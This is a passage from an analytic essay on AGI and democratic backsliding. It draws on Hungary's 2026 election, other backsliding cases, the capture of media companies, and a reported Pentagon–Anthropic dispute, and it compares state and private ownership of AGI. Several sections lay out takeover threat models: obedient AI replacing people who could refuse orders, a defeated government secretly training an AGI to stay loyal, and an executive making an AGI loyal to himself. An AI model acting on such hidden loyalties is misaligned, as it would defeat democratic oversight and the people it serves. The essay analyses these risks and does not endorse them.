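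Other sceptics doubt that an autocrat who adopted AI would be secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that states are increasingly vulnerable to hacking, that AI cannot feel loyalty or honour, and that rulers who justify themselves by economic growth are in danger when growth stops. The hacking argument is the most convincing. If one AI system did the work of 100,000 officials, a rival who broke into it could take over all of that work at once. The lack of loyalty seems less important, since a ruler needs obedience more than devotion. 80,000 Hours adds that a leader who suspected that an AGI had its own aims might be afraid to rely on it for a power grab.

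Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most organisations will adopt AGI more slowly than its developers expect. Their argument is less reassuring about a backsliding government, because such a government is trying to remove many of the constraints that slow adoption. A hospital hesitates to use an unreliable system because patients can sue it and regulators can close it. A leader who has weakened the courts faces less of that pressure. Such a leader may not mind if a system that selects people for investigation is often wrong, as long as the mistakes harm opponents. In the Veterans Affairs case, the tool's errors did not stop officials from using it.

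Slow adoption would still help by giving voters more chances to remove the leader. If it took thirty years instead of five to replace the officials, soldiers and workers who can refuse an order, voters would have several more elections while those people were still in their jobs.

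## Could an eroded democracy still recover if its government held AGI?

Viktor Orbán began dismantling the checks on Hungary's government in 2010, and Hungarians re-elected him three times before voting him out on April 12, 2026. By then he had loyal judges, control of most of the media and an election law he had designed, but no AGI. His defeat shows which ways of removing an entrenched leader still worked in Hungary, and so which ones an AGI would have had to block to keep him in power.

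### How Orbán lost

Péter Magyar, who beat Orbán, had belonged to Orbán's party, Fidesz, for about twenty years. He broke with it in early 2024, during a scandal over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped cover up child abuse in a state home. He then took over a little-known party called Tisza. Two years later Tisza won 54 percent of the vote to Fidesz's 38, on a turnout of 79 percent. It took 141 of the 199 seats, more than the 133 needed to amend the constitution.

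Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that this result was almost exactly that of 2022 with the parties reversed. In 2022, Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats. Kelemen (2026) writes in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* that Orbán had designed the system to reward the largest party because he expected his opponents to stay divided. Magyar united most of them, so his party received the extra seats.

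Magyar also had to win the countryside. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that rural districts sometimes had as few as 30,000 voters, while city districts had up to 90,000, so a rural vote counted for much more. Nearly all village mayors were loyal to Fidesz, and some bought votes or threatened to withhold state benefits. Earlier opposition candidates had rarely campaigned outside the big cities. Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day, and on election night his party, Tisza, led in 93 of the 106 districts.

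Kelemen thinks the economy mattered most. Many voters knew that the government was corrupt but tolerated it while their living standards rose. Then inflation climbed and growth stalled. At the end of 2022 the European Union began suspending payments to Hungary over corruption and breaches of the rule of law, which slowed the economy further and left Orbán with less money for his supporters. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the lost funds, since other European countries also had high inflation in those years.

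Orbán's allies tried to stop Magyar by other means. Scheppele reports that the security services infiltrated his campaign, and that a Fidesz agent briefly became his girlfriend and recorded their conversations. Prosecutors wanted to charge him with throwing someone's phone into the Danube after a late-night brawl, but the European Parliament, of which he was a member, refused to lift his immunity. Somebody then published a photograph of a rumpled hotel bed and hinted that a video would follow. Magyar's supporters responded with AI-generated pictures of Orbán in bed with Vladimir Putin, among others, and the video never appeared. Scheppele thinks that by then nobody could have told a real video from the fakes.

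*The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh, 2026) gives much of the credit to people outside Tisza. Civic groups had documented irregularities over several elections and knew where to expect them. Shortly before the vote, the documentary *The Price of a Vote* showed bribery and intimidation in poor villages, and on election day volunteers went to such places to observe. Independent news sites, many now funded by readers, did the reporting that public television no longer did. Whistleblowers from the police and the army trusted these sites enough to bring them allegations of abuse of power.

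### Why he left office

Orbán conceded quickly. Végh argues that mass fraud or open repression would have harmed him badly, because his government claimed to rule by popular consent and the economy depended on foreign investment. This is plausible, though only Orbán knows his reasons. The 16-point margin was also too large to overturn with the small-scale manipulation that Fidesz was used to. And soldiers and police officers were already talking to reporters, so Orbán couldn't be sure that they would obey an order to keep him in power.

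He also had less to lose than most defeated autocrats. He had lost elections in 2002 and 2006 and come back stronger in 2010, and this time he left behind officials whose terms would outlast the new parliament. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, lists many of them, including a Constitutional Court president with a term until 2037 and a head of the state audit office with a term until 2034. The audit chief also sat on a three-member Fiscal Council that could block the national budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had no budget by March 31. A leader whose appointees can obstruct the next government in this way may find it easier to concede.

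### Repair or repetition?

Magyar took office in May. His government ended the long state of emergency and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had used to investigate critics. It also reached a deal with the EU to release 16.4 billion euros and proposed limiting prime ministers to eight years in office, which would apply to Magyar and prevent Orbán from returning to the job.

The main conflict was over President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. Magyar called him Orbán's "puppet" and told him to resign. Sulyok refused, and on May 29 he asked the Venice Commission for an assessment, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026). In July parliament voted 139 to six to pass the seventeenth amendment to the Basic Law, which ended Sulyok's term. Fidesz boycotted the session. Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment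 to oust president* reports that Magyar threatened to impeach Sulyok if he did not sign the amendment within five days. He signed on the last day. Orbán responded that "tyranny is no longer a threat, but a reality", according to AP's *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026).

Scheppele had expected Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to block the most important reforms, leaving Hungary stuck like Poland. That did not happen, mainly because Magyar could change the constitution. The same amendment set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which retired the Court's president, Péter Polt. According to a Fidesz document described in Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026), the amendment cut short the terms of five judges in all.

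Human Rights Watch supported undoing Fidesz's appointments but objected to the way Magyar did it. The government gave the public five days to comment on the amendment. The age limit resembled a Fidesz tactic from 2011, when the party lowered the retirement age for judges to force out senior ones, which the EU's highest court found unlawful the next year. The government chose not to use Hungary's existing impeachment procedure for presidents because the Constitutional Court would have conducted the impeachment, and Fidesz had chosen the court's judges.

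The amendment also bars people from parliament once they have served twelve years there, and it counts past service. Tisza's members are nearly all new, so the rule affects Fidesz's veterans most. Gergely Gulyás, who led Fidesz's parliamentary group, resigned because he could not run again. In Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), the Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi says the changes are retroactive and aimed at particular people, and calls them "political revenge".

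Bermeo's definition suggests judging each change by whether it makes the executive harder to challenge, and by that test the record is mixed. The twelve-year rule fails because it lets the majority decide which opponents voters may choose. Other changes pass, since Supreme Court judges will now elect their own president and Hungary is joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which can investigate Magyar's ministers as well as Orbán's. Removing Sulyok took away a possible check on the executive, though he had shown little interest in acting as one before April. His successor, András Baka, is a former chief justice whom Orbán's government had removed for criticising its judicial reforms. Baka told parliament that change should not come through "revenge", AP (2026) reports.

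The Constitutional Court has also struck down parts of a government law on state assets, finding, among other things, that it restricted some minority investors without good reason. The prime minister blamed lobbying by oligarchs and promised to settle the matter within days, according to Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar*. Rewriting the law to meet the judges' objections would respect the Court, while using the two-thirds majority to overrule it would repeat what Orbán did in 2010.

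On December 4 the government published a draft law on how Hungary should write a new constitution. Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026) describes a forty-member body that would comment on the text. The governing party would nominate ten members, other parties ten, civic groups seven, and legal and academic institutions the remaining thirteen. The government would write the text and could reject the body's advice, but would have to explain why. Voters would decide in a referendum. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) reports that the public has until January 15 to comment on the draft law. This is much better than the nine days of debate Fidesz allowed in 2011, though one party still controls the text.

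Outside judgments differ mostly in how far they trust Magyar. In September, Carothers (2026) wrote in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that the news was good overall and that the government had "serious democratic intentions". Three weeks later, Sadurski wrote that the government was using Fidesz's own methods against it, and he was unsure whether this would end well. The Venice Commission visited in late October, and its advice is not binding. So far the evidence fits "repair" better than "repetition", but Magyar's government can rewrite the constitution alone, so it would have to choose to stop, and it hasn't had to make that choice yet.

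### Poland, Brazil and South Korea

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed for eight years and captured public television, the prosecutors and the highest courts. It never had enough seats to change the constitution, and Scheppele notes that public protest often stopped it from going further. Private media also survived. In 2021, after pressure from Washington, Poland's president, a PiS ally, vetoed a law that would have forced the American owner of TVN, a channel critical of the government, to sell it. In October 2023 about 74 percent of voters turned out, and three opposition groups together won a majority. They had no supermajority either, so the president's veto and the Constitutional Tribunal have blocked many of their attempts to undo what PiS had built.

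Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022 by less than two percentage points. The electoral court announced the result that evening, and Bolsonaro's ally at the head of the lower house soon accepted it. The commanders of the army and the air force later testified that Bolsonaro had discussed with them a plan to stay in power and that they had refused to join. His supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023, but no significant armed force came to their aid. The Supreme Federal Tribunal sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Scheppele gives much of the credit for this outcome to independent police, prosecutors and judges, whom Bolsonaro had not managed to replace in four years. She adds that Congress has since overridden a presidential veto to cut the sentence to two years.

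South Korea's crisis lasted about six hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff slowed them down while lawmakers climbed the fences. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had told him by phone to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Parliament impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. Because this was an attempted self-coup in a healthy democracy, it is weaker evidence about slow erosion than the other cases, but it is the clearest example of soldiers' choices deciding the outcome.

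### What an AGI could do to each channel of recovery

Six things recur in these cases: an honest vote count, defectors from the ruling party, independent media and organisers, officials or soldiers who refuse orders, courts, and outside money or pressure. There is no direct evidence of how an AGI would affect each of them, so its effects can only be inferred from these cases.

An AGI may not help a government much in falsifying an election count if people count paper ballots by hand in thousands of places while rival parties watch. It could help more with intimidation before the vote. A Fidesz mayor who wanted to frighten villagers had to know who depended on which benefit, and an AGI with access to welfare records could work that out for the whole country. The opposition could use AI to check photographed tally sheets within hours and look for odd results, but proving that it won would not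 by itself remove the government. In 2024 Venezuela's opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that it had won by a wide margin, but Nicolás Maduro kept the presidency.

**Defectors.** An AGI would probably make defectors less able to help a democracy recover. Magyar knew how Fidesz ran elections because he had grown up politically inside the party. A government with an AGI could search officials' messages, debts and travel for signs of disloyalty, and stop someone like Magyar before the public had heard of him. It might also need fewer insiders, which would leave fewer people who could defect. AI could help a defector build a campaign with few staff, but it could not provide the courage or twenty years of inside knowledge.

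**Media and organisers.** Here AI could help the opposition a good deal. Reporters could search leaked contracts for corruption, and a small party could answer every smear within minutes. The fake pictures that weakened the hotel-room threat were a modest example, made with existing tools. Such fakes could also hurt the opposition, because a public that doubts every video will doubt a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe. Rallies are harder to undermine. Magyar got round the government's media by meeting people in person, and even if an AGI identified everyone in the crowd, the government would still need police officers or machines to stop them from coming.

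All this assumes that the opposition has its own AI. If the state runs the only leading project, its director could deny the opposition access or give it a worse system. Journalists who used the government's AGI to study leaked documents might also reveal them to the government.

**Refusal** is the channel an AGI could weaken most. Scheppele reports that after Orbán's defeat, thumb drives leaked from one ministry after another, holding scans of documents his people had ordered shredded. Somebody had to copy those papers before destroying them. An obedient AI system would have deleted the files and kept no copy. South Korea's special forces commander could decide not to drag lawmakers from their chamber, but machines trained to obey the president might have done it before the vote. The opposition cannot make up for this with its own AI, because that AI cannot refuse an order on a soldier's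 behalf.

**Courts.** An AGI could draft decrees faster than judges could review them, and find new legal grounds whenever a court rejected the old ones. Opposition lawyers could use AI to challenge each decree just as quickly, but judges would still lack the time to hear every case unless they used AI too, and then it would matter who had supplied it. Somebody also has to carry out a court's rulings. Yoon's removal worked because South Korea's officials accepted that he was no longer president, so courts depend heavily on the previous channel.

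**Outside money and pressure.** Hungary needed EU money, so the EU could hurt Orbán by withholding it. A government with a large income from its own AGI would need foreign money less, and other countries might start to need its AGI. A small country would probably still import the chips for its data centres, giving foreign governments a new way to pressure it, but nobody has comparable leverage over the United States.

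An AGI could also remove voters' reason for wanting change. If Kelemen is right that Hungarians tolerated corruption until their incomes suffered, a government with AGI revenue could keep incomes rising and might never face an electorate as angry as the one of 2026. Orbán could then have won even with an honest count and a free press. But he lost despite having spies in his rival's campaign and controlling most of the media, so more surveillance and propaganda would not necessarily have made him more popular.

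An AGI seems unlikely to block every route to recovery at once. The things that help voters choose a new government, such as local counting and face-to-face campaigning, look fairly robust. The pressures that make a defeated leader leave look much less robust. Orbán left at least partly because staying would have been expensive and he could not count on the police and the army. If he'd had reliable machines to use instead, and an income that didn't depend on foreign investors, he would have had less to lose by staying.

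Orbán would also have had more to lose by leaving office if his government had held an AGI. As it was, he could concede in the hope of returning in 2030, with friends still in many offices. A leader who handed over an AGI would give a rival the means to investigate him thoroughly and perhaps to keep him out of power for good, so even a moderately corrupt leader would have a strong motive to refuse.

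### The winner inherits the AGI

Hungary's second lesson is that when a leader does lose power, his successor inherits whatever he built. Magyar inherited the seat bonus that turned 54 percent of the vote into power over the whole constitution, as well as TEK, an anti-terrorism police force that in practice had worked for Orbán personally. He dismissed TEK's head within weeks and promised to review how the police are organised. He also extended Orbán's migration emergency.

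A new leader would be much more tempted to keep using the powers he inherited if they included an AGI project. Zsuzsanna Szelényi, writing for Social Europe, describes a "post-illiberal trilemma" in which a new government has to undo the damage quickly, govern democratically and obey the constitution, but these aims conflict. An AGI would help most with speed. It could trace stolen public money through thousands of companies, identify officials who had broken the law, and draft replacements for sixteen years of legislation.

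Hungary's new asset recovery office shows that a new government's first use of an AGI would have a respectable purpose. Carothers says that the office has broad powers to investigate and enforce, and that recovering the money will be slow because Fidesz made much of its corruption legal. Any honest minister would want an AGI for this work. But the office would mostly be investigating the previous government's friends, and Fidesz already complains that people have too few ways to appeal against it. With an AGI, the office could easily go from recovering stolen money to enforcing the law selectively.

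The handover would be dangerous. Four weeks passed between Hungary's election and the first session of the new parliament, long enough for Orbán's people to order documents shredded. A defeated government with an AGI could use four weeks to delete the record of what it had asked the system to do, copy the weights, or have engineers train the system to stay secretly loyal to it. The new ministers would then have to decide whether to trust a system their opponents had built, probably with advice from the people who had run it for those opponents.

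Newly elected leaders could shut the project down, but by then the AGI might be running hospitals and tax collection, and a rival country might have one too. They could also share control with the courts and the opposition, but that would mean giving up power when they most wanted to use it. If they did neither, the AGI would stay with the executive, and whoever won the next election would inherit it. Hungary's next election is due in 2030, and Orbán still leads the party that won 38 percent of the vote in 2026.

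## Would a private AGI company be harder for such a leader to take over?

According to premise 4, a private AGI project is less exposed to such a leader than a public one, because the leader would have to get the system from a company rather than inherit it on taking office. Hungary, Turkey and India provide a test of this premise. Private owners controlled much of the critical press in all three countries under Orbán, Erdoğan and Modi, and many of those owners have since lost their companies.

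### How media owners lost their companies

Orbán's allies bought up Hungary's private media piece by piece. In early 2016 a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom sold the news site Origo to a company with links to the central bank governor's family. That October the publisher of Népszabadság, the biggest political daily, closed the paper overnight, and within weeks a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros had bought the publisher. Mészáros, a former gas fitter from Orbán's home village, later became the richest man in Hungary. On November 28, 2018, he and other owners friendly to Orbán donated more than 400 newspapers, websites and stations to a new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). A week later the government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which kept the competition authority from examining it.

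State advertising helped to pay for these outlets. Ministries, the national lottery and state-owned companies placed most of their advertising in friendly media and little in critical media. Lajos Simicska, an old school friend of Orbán's who had managed Fidesz's money, fell out with him in February 2015. Simicska's newspaper and television channel then lost their state advertising, and his construction firm stopped winning the public contracts it had depended on. He closed the newspaper, Magyar Nemzet, days after Orbán won the 2018 election, and sold his other businesses that summer. The television channel was supporting the government again within weeks.

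The German-owned broadcaster RTL did better. In 2014 parliament passed a tax on advertising revenue with a top rate of 40 percent, and RTL had to pay most of it. RTL expanded its evening news, reported more on corruption and complained to the European Commission. A year later the government replaced the tax with a flat rate of 5.3 percent. RTL had a large audience, a parent company outside Hungary and a foreign authority it could appeal to.

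In Turkey, Aydın Doğan owned several leading newspapers and television channels. In 2008 they covered a German fraud case against a Turkish charity linked to Erdoğan's party, and Erdoğan told his supporters to stop buying the papers. The next year tax inspectors fined the group about $500 million and then about $2.5 billion. Doğan settled for much less, but he sold two newspapers in 2011 and the rest of his media in 2018, for roughly $900 million. The buyers, the Demirören family, supported the government, and a state-owned bank reportedly lent them most of the price.

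After the coup attempt of July 2016, the Turkish state also took companies without paying for them. Emergency decrees let a public fund, set up to deal with failed banks, run businesses if prosecutors accused their owners of supporting Gülen. The fund soon controlled about 1,000 companies, including a gold-mining group and a large furniture maker. Some owners may have financed Gülen's network, but they lost their firms long before any court had ruled on the accusations.

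The Indian television channel NDTV changed hands through a loan. In 2009 its founders, Prannoy and Radhika Roy, borrowed about four billion rupees from a little-known company. The lender could convert the debt into nearly all of the holding company through which the Roys owned 29 percent of the channel. In August 2022 the group of Gautam Adani, a billionaire widely considered close to Modi, bought the lender and used this right. The Roys said nobody had consulted them. By the end of December Adani's group owned almost 65 percent of NDTV, and the founders had sold most of their remaining shares. No public evidence shows that the government arranged the takeover, but the Roys had been under investigation since the searches of 2017, which probably made it harder for them to find a friendlier lender.

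These leaders and their allies used five levers, and each has an equivalent for an AGI company.

| Lever | Use against media owners | Possible use against an AGI company |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Hungarian state advertising went to friendly outlets | Cancel government contracts and press other contractors to follow |
| Licences | In September 2020 Hungary's regulator refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a critical station, which lost its frequency in February 2021 | Delay permits for data centres, power lines or chip exports |
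| Tax | Turkish inspectors fined Doğan's group about $3 billion | Audit the company, or design a tax that falls mainly on it |
| Credit | A Turkish state bank reportedly financed Doğan's buyer | Lend to rivals and lean on the company's lenders |
| Friendly buyers | Mészáros, the Demirören family and Adani's group | Help a loyal investor to acquire control |

None of these methods requires the state to own the company, but they take years. KESMA was founded more than eight years after Orbán returned to power, Doğan made its final sale ten years after Erdoğan called for a boycott, and NDTV was taken over eight years after Modi took office. A leader who inherited an AGI project under a ministry would not face this delay.

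An AGI company would be harder to bully than a newspaper in some ways, since it would be far richer and the government might depend on its products. But it would also be easier to seize and keep, because its data centres stand in known places and need enormous amounts of electricity. Most of the journalists at Index, Hungary's leading news site, resigned in 2020 over political pressure and founded Telex with donations from readers. Engineers who left a captured AGI company could not replace its computers with donations.

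### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the American government tried to make the AI company Anthropic change its terms, a dispute recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these terms applied, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

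In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

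Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress had created mainly to keep foreign saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated as essential a company that the first treated as a danger to national security. Hegseth carried out only the first, so nobody knows whether the courts would have let him use the Act to rewrite a company's terms.

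Amodei said publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Hegseth then announced that no business working with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and also supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

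Agencies began to comply within hours. The State Department sent a message saying to cancel everything "ASAP", and Bill Pulte's housing finance agency announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

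The government presented all this as a defence of democratic control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that such control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department phone the company for permission when it needed an exception.

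An elected government can reasonably refuse to run a war on such terms. But Anthropic had offered to leave, and Judge Rita Lin wrote in a March ruling that the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). The government's argument justifies changing suppliers, but not trying to stop thousands of other businesses from buying Claude for their own purposes.

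### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by "an adversary". Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract on March 4, a day after the formal designation, and written "I think we are very close here", so it is unlikely that he believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

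Anthropic lost one claim in California. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked any constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. Her ruling also leaves the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The case in Washington, D.C. had the opposite result. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the ban two to one.

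National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product the government uses. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review adds that even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying might count as a risk.

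The two courts also disagreed about retaliation. The Washington majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only after the company refused its contract terms. This timing is good evidence that the refusal mattered, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to ban all commercial dealings with the company. Lin's account of a public punishment explains the attempted ban much better. The Washington court reviewed a narrower measure, so both courts may be largely right about the measures before them.

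Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers.

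### How much the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept both limits and stayed in business. The Washington judges noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the ban. The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, Amodei discussed the company's new model, Mythos, with White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. A company whose product is hard to replace can refuse a president's demands and stay in business, at least for some months.

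The head of a federal AI laboratory could not have done the same. Hegseth's demand would have been an order, and a director who refused it could have been fired immediately. Anthropic won in California largely because a company has a constitutional right to criticise the government. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that public employees have no such protection for what they say as part of their official duties. A federal laboratory would also have had no revenue from other customers during the dispute.

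But Anthropic survived partly because American courts still restrain the president. It spent 27 days under the full measures before Lin suspended them, and the threat to its business grew throughout. Doğan could also sue, but he still sold. If the leader had chosen most of the country's judges, the court might never have granted the injunction. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence about leaders who have already removed the limits on their power than about those still testing them.

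The refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon could do with AI, because one company's refusal matters much less when another will sell something almost as good. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater".

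Even the Pentagon's use of Claude was largely outside Anthropic's control. The California court found that the company cannot see what the department asks Claude, and cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. Its limits on surveillance and weapons were only written terms. A leader who had an AGI running on government computers could ignore such limits. The company could respond only by withholding the next version, which would be too late if the current one were already good enough to watch the opposition.

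Anthropic could have trained Claude to refuse the prohibited tasks, so that the limits did not depend on anyone's honesty. Under the September ruling, such training lets the Pentagon call a supplier a risk. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Other companies will have noticed, and one with less money or less popular products than Anthropic may decide not to argue.

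### When the company's leader is the danger

A company that is able to refuse a bad government can also refuse a good one. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to the Crimean coast to support an attack on the Russian fleet there. He declined, saying he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. Some people who admire Anthropic's refusal deplore Musk's, but in both cases an unelected executive decided how far an army could use his technology. An executive who controlled an AGI could make such decisions about most of what a government does.

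Boards are supposed to control chief executives, but their record in AI is not encouraging. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Meta's board could not remove Mark Zuckerberg against his will, because he has about 60 percent of the votes despite owning about 13 percent of the shares. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without its consent.

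OpenAI's employees had more power over the company than its directors did. They used that power to bring back their chief executive, but they could presumably have used it against him if he had tried something outrageous. An AGI that did the engineers' work would remove this check too, especially if the chief executive had secretly made it loyal to him.

Companies have governed before. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the British East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world. By the early nineteenth century the company had a private army of more than 200,000 men, larger than the armies of many European states. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773 but took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. The company could rule India because the states there were weak or divided, and because the British state, which could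 have stopped it, profited from it for decades. An AGI company in a rich democracy would find it much harder to take power, because it would start with no army and face a powerful government.

A company might not need an army to take control of a country, however. If AGI did most paid work, the company that owned it could become the largest taxpayer, the largest advertiser and the supplier every ministry depended on. Politicians would be reluctant to offend it. AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation. The owner of an AGI could afford to spend far more. The country might still hold elections, but candidates might be unable to win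 or govern without the company's help.

The company's leader and the country's leader could also work together. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to recommend how the United States can keep its military advantage, and named Musk as one of its leaders. Musk also heads an AI company, and another co-leader, Palmer Luckey, founded the weapons maker Anduril. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued over the panel's secrecy, and that a judge ordered the Pentagon on November 23 to preserve its records. She has not decided whether it broke the law. Advising the Pentagon is very different from helping a president entrench himself, but an executive who wants defence contracts has an obvious reason to help the government. In Hungary, KESMA's donors had grown rich under the government.

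### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation shows how these dangers trade off. Let *p* be the chance that the government turns autocratic during the project's life. Let *c* be the chance that such a government can commandeer a private AGI, whether by force, pressure or a deal with its owners. Let *r* be the chance that a company uses its AGI to seize power, minus the chance that the head of a public project would do the same.

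Under state control, a government that turns autocratic automatically gets the AGI, so the risk is *p*, the probability that the government turns autocratic. Under private ownership, the risk is *pc* + *r*, where *c* is the probability that an autocratic government succeeds in taking the AGI and *r* is the probability that the company seizes power. State control is riskier only if *p*(1 − *c*) is larger than *r*.

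If *p* is 15 percent, the middle of the ten-year range suggested earlier for the United States, and *c* is 60 percent, then *p*(1 − *c*) is 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 percent. State control is then riskier than private ownership if the added chance of a company takeover is below 6 percent, and less risky if it is above. The table gives this threshold for other values of *p* and *c*.

| Chance that the government turns autocratic (*p*) | *c* = 30% | *c* = 60% | *c* = 90% |
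|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 10.5% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 10% | 2.5% |

What happened to the media owners suggests that *c* is well above one half, given enough years. RTL's success and Anthropic's survival suggest that it is below 100 percent, although in both cases the courts still had some power over the government. We have no comparable record for *r*, since no company has had an AGI. One could defend a figure below 1 percent by pointing to the power of modern states, or above 10 percent by taking Forethought's scenario of a runaway lead seriously. The threshold of 6 percent lies between them, so somebody who is unsure about *r* can't settle the question with the formula.

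The two dangers are hard to reduce together. A government that can easily seize a company is well placed to stop it from taking over the country, which makes *r* small, but a later autocrat could seize the company just as easily, which makes *c* large. Weakening the government's powers over companies lowers *c* but raises *r*. With *p* at 15 percent, lowering *c* from 90 to 20 percent raises the threshold from 1.5 to 12 percent, which helps the case for private ownership only if *r* rises by less than 10.5 percentage points.

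The formula also assumes that *p* is the same whoever owns the AGI. But if premise 3 is right, and an AGI in government hands makes it easier for a leader to become an autocrat, state control raises *p*. Suppose it raises *p* from 15 to 20 percent. The risk under state control is then 20 percent, the autocratic part of the risk under private ownership is still 9 percent, and the threshold for *r* rises from 6 to 11 percent. This is probably the most important correction in favour of private ownership.

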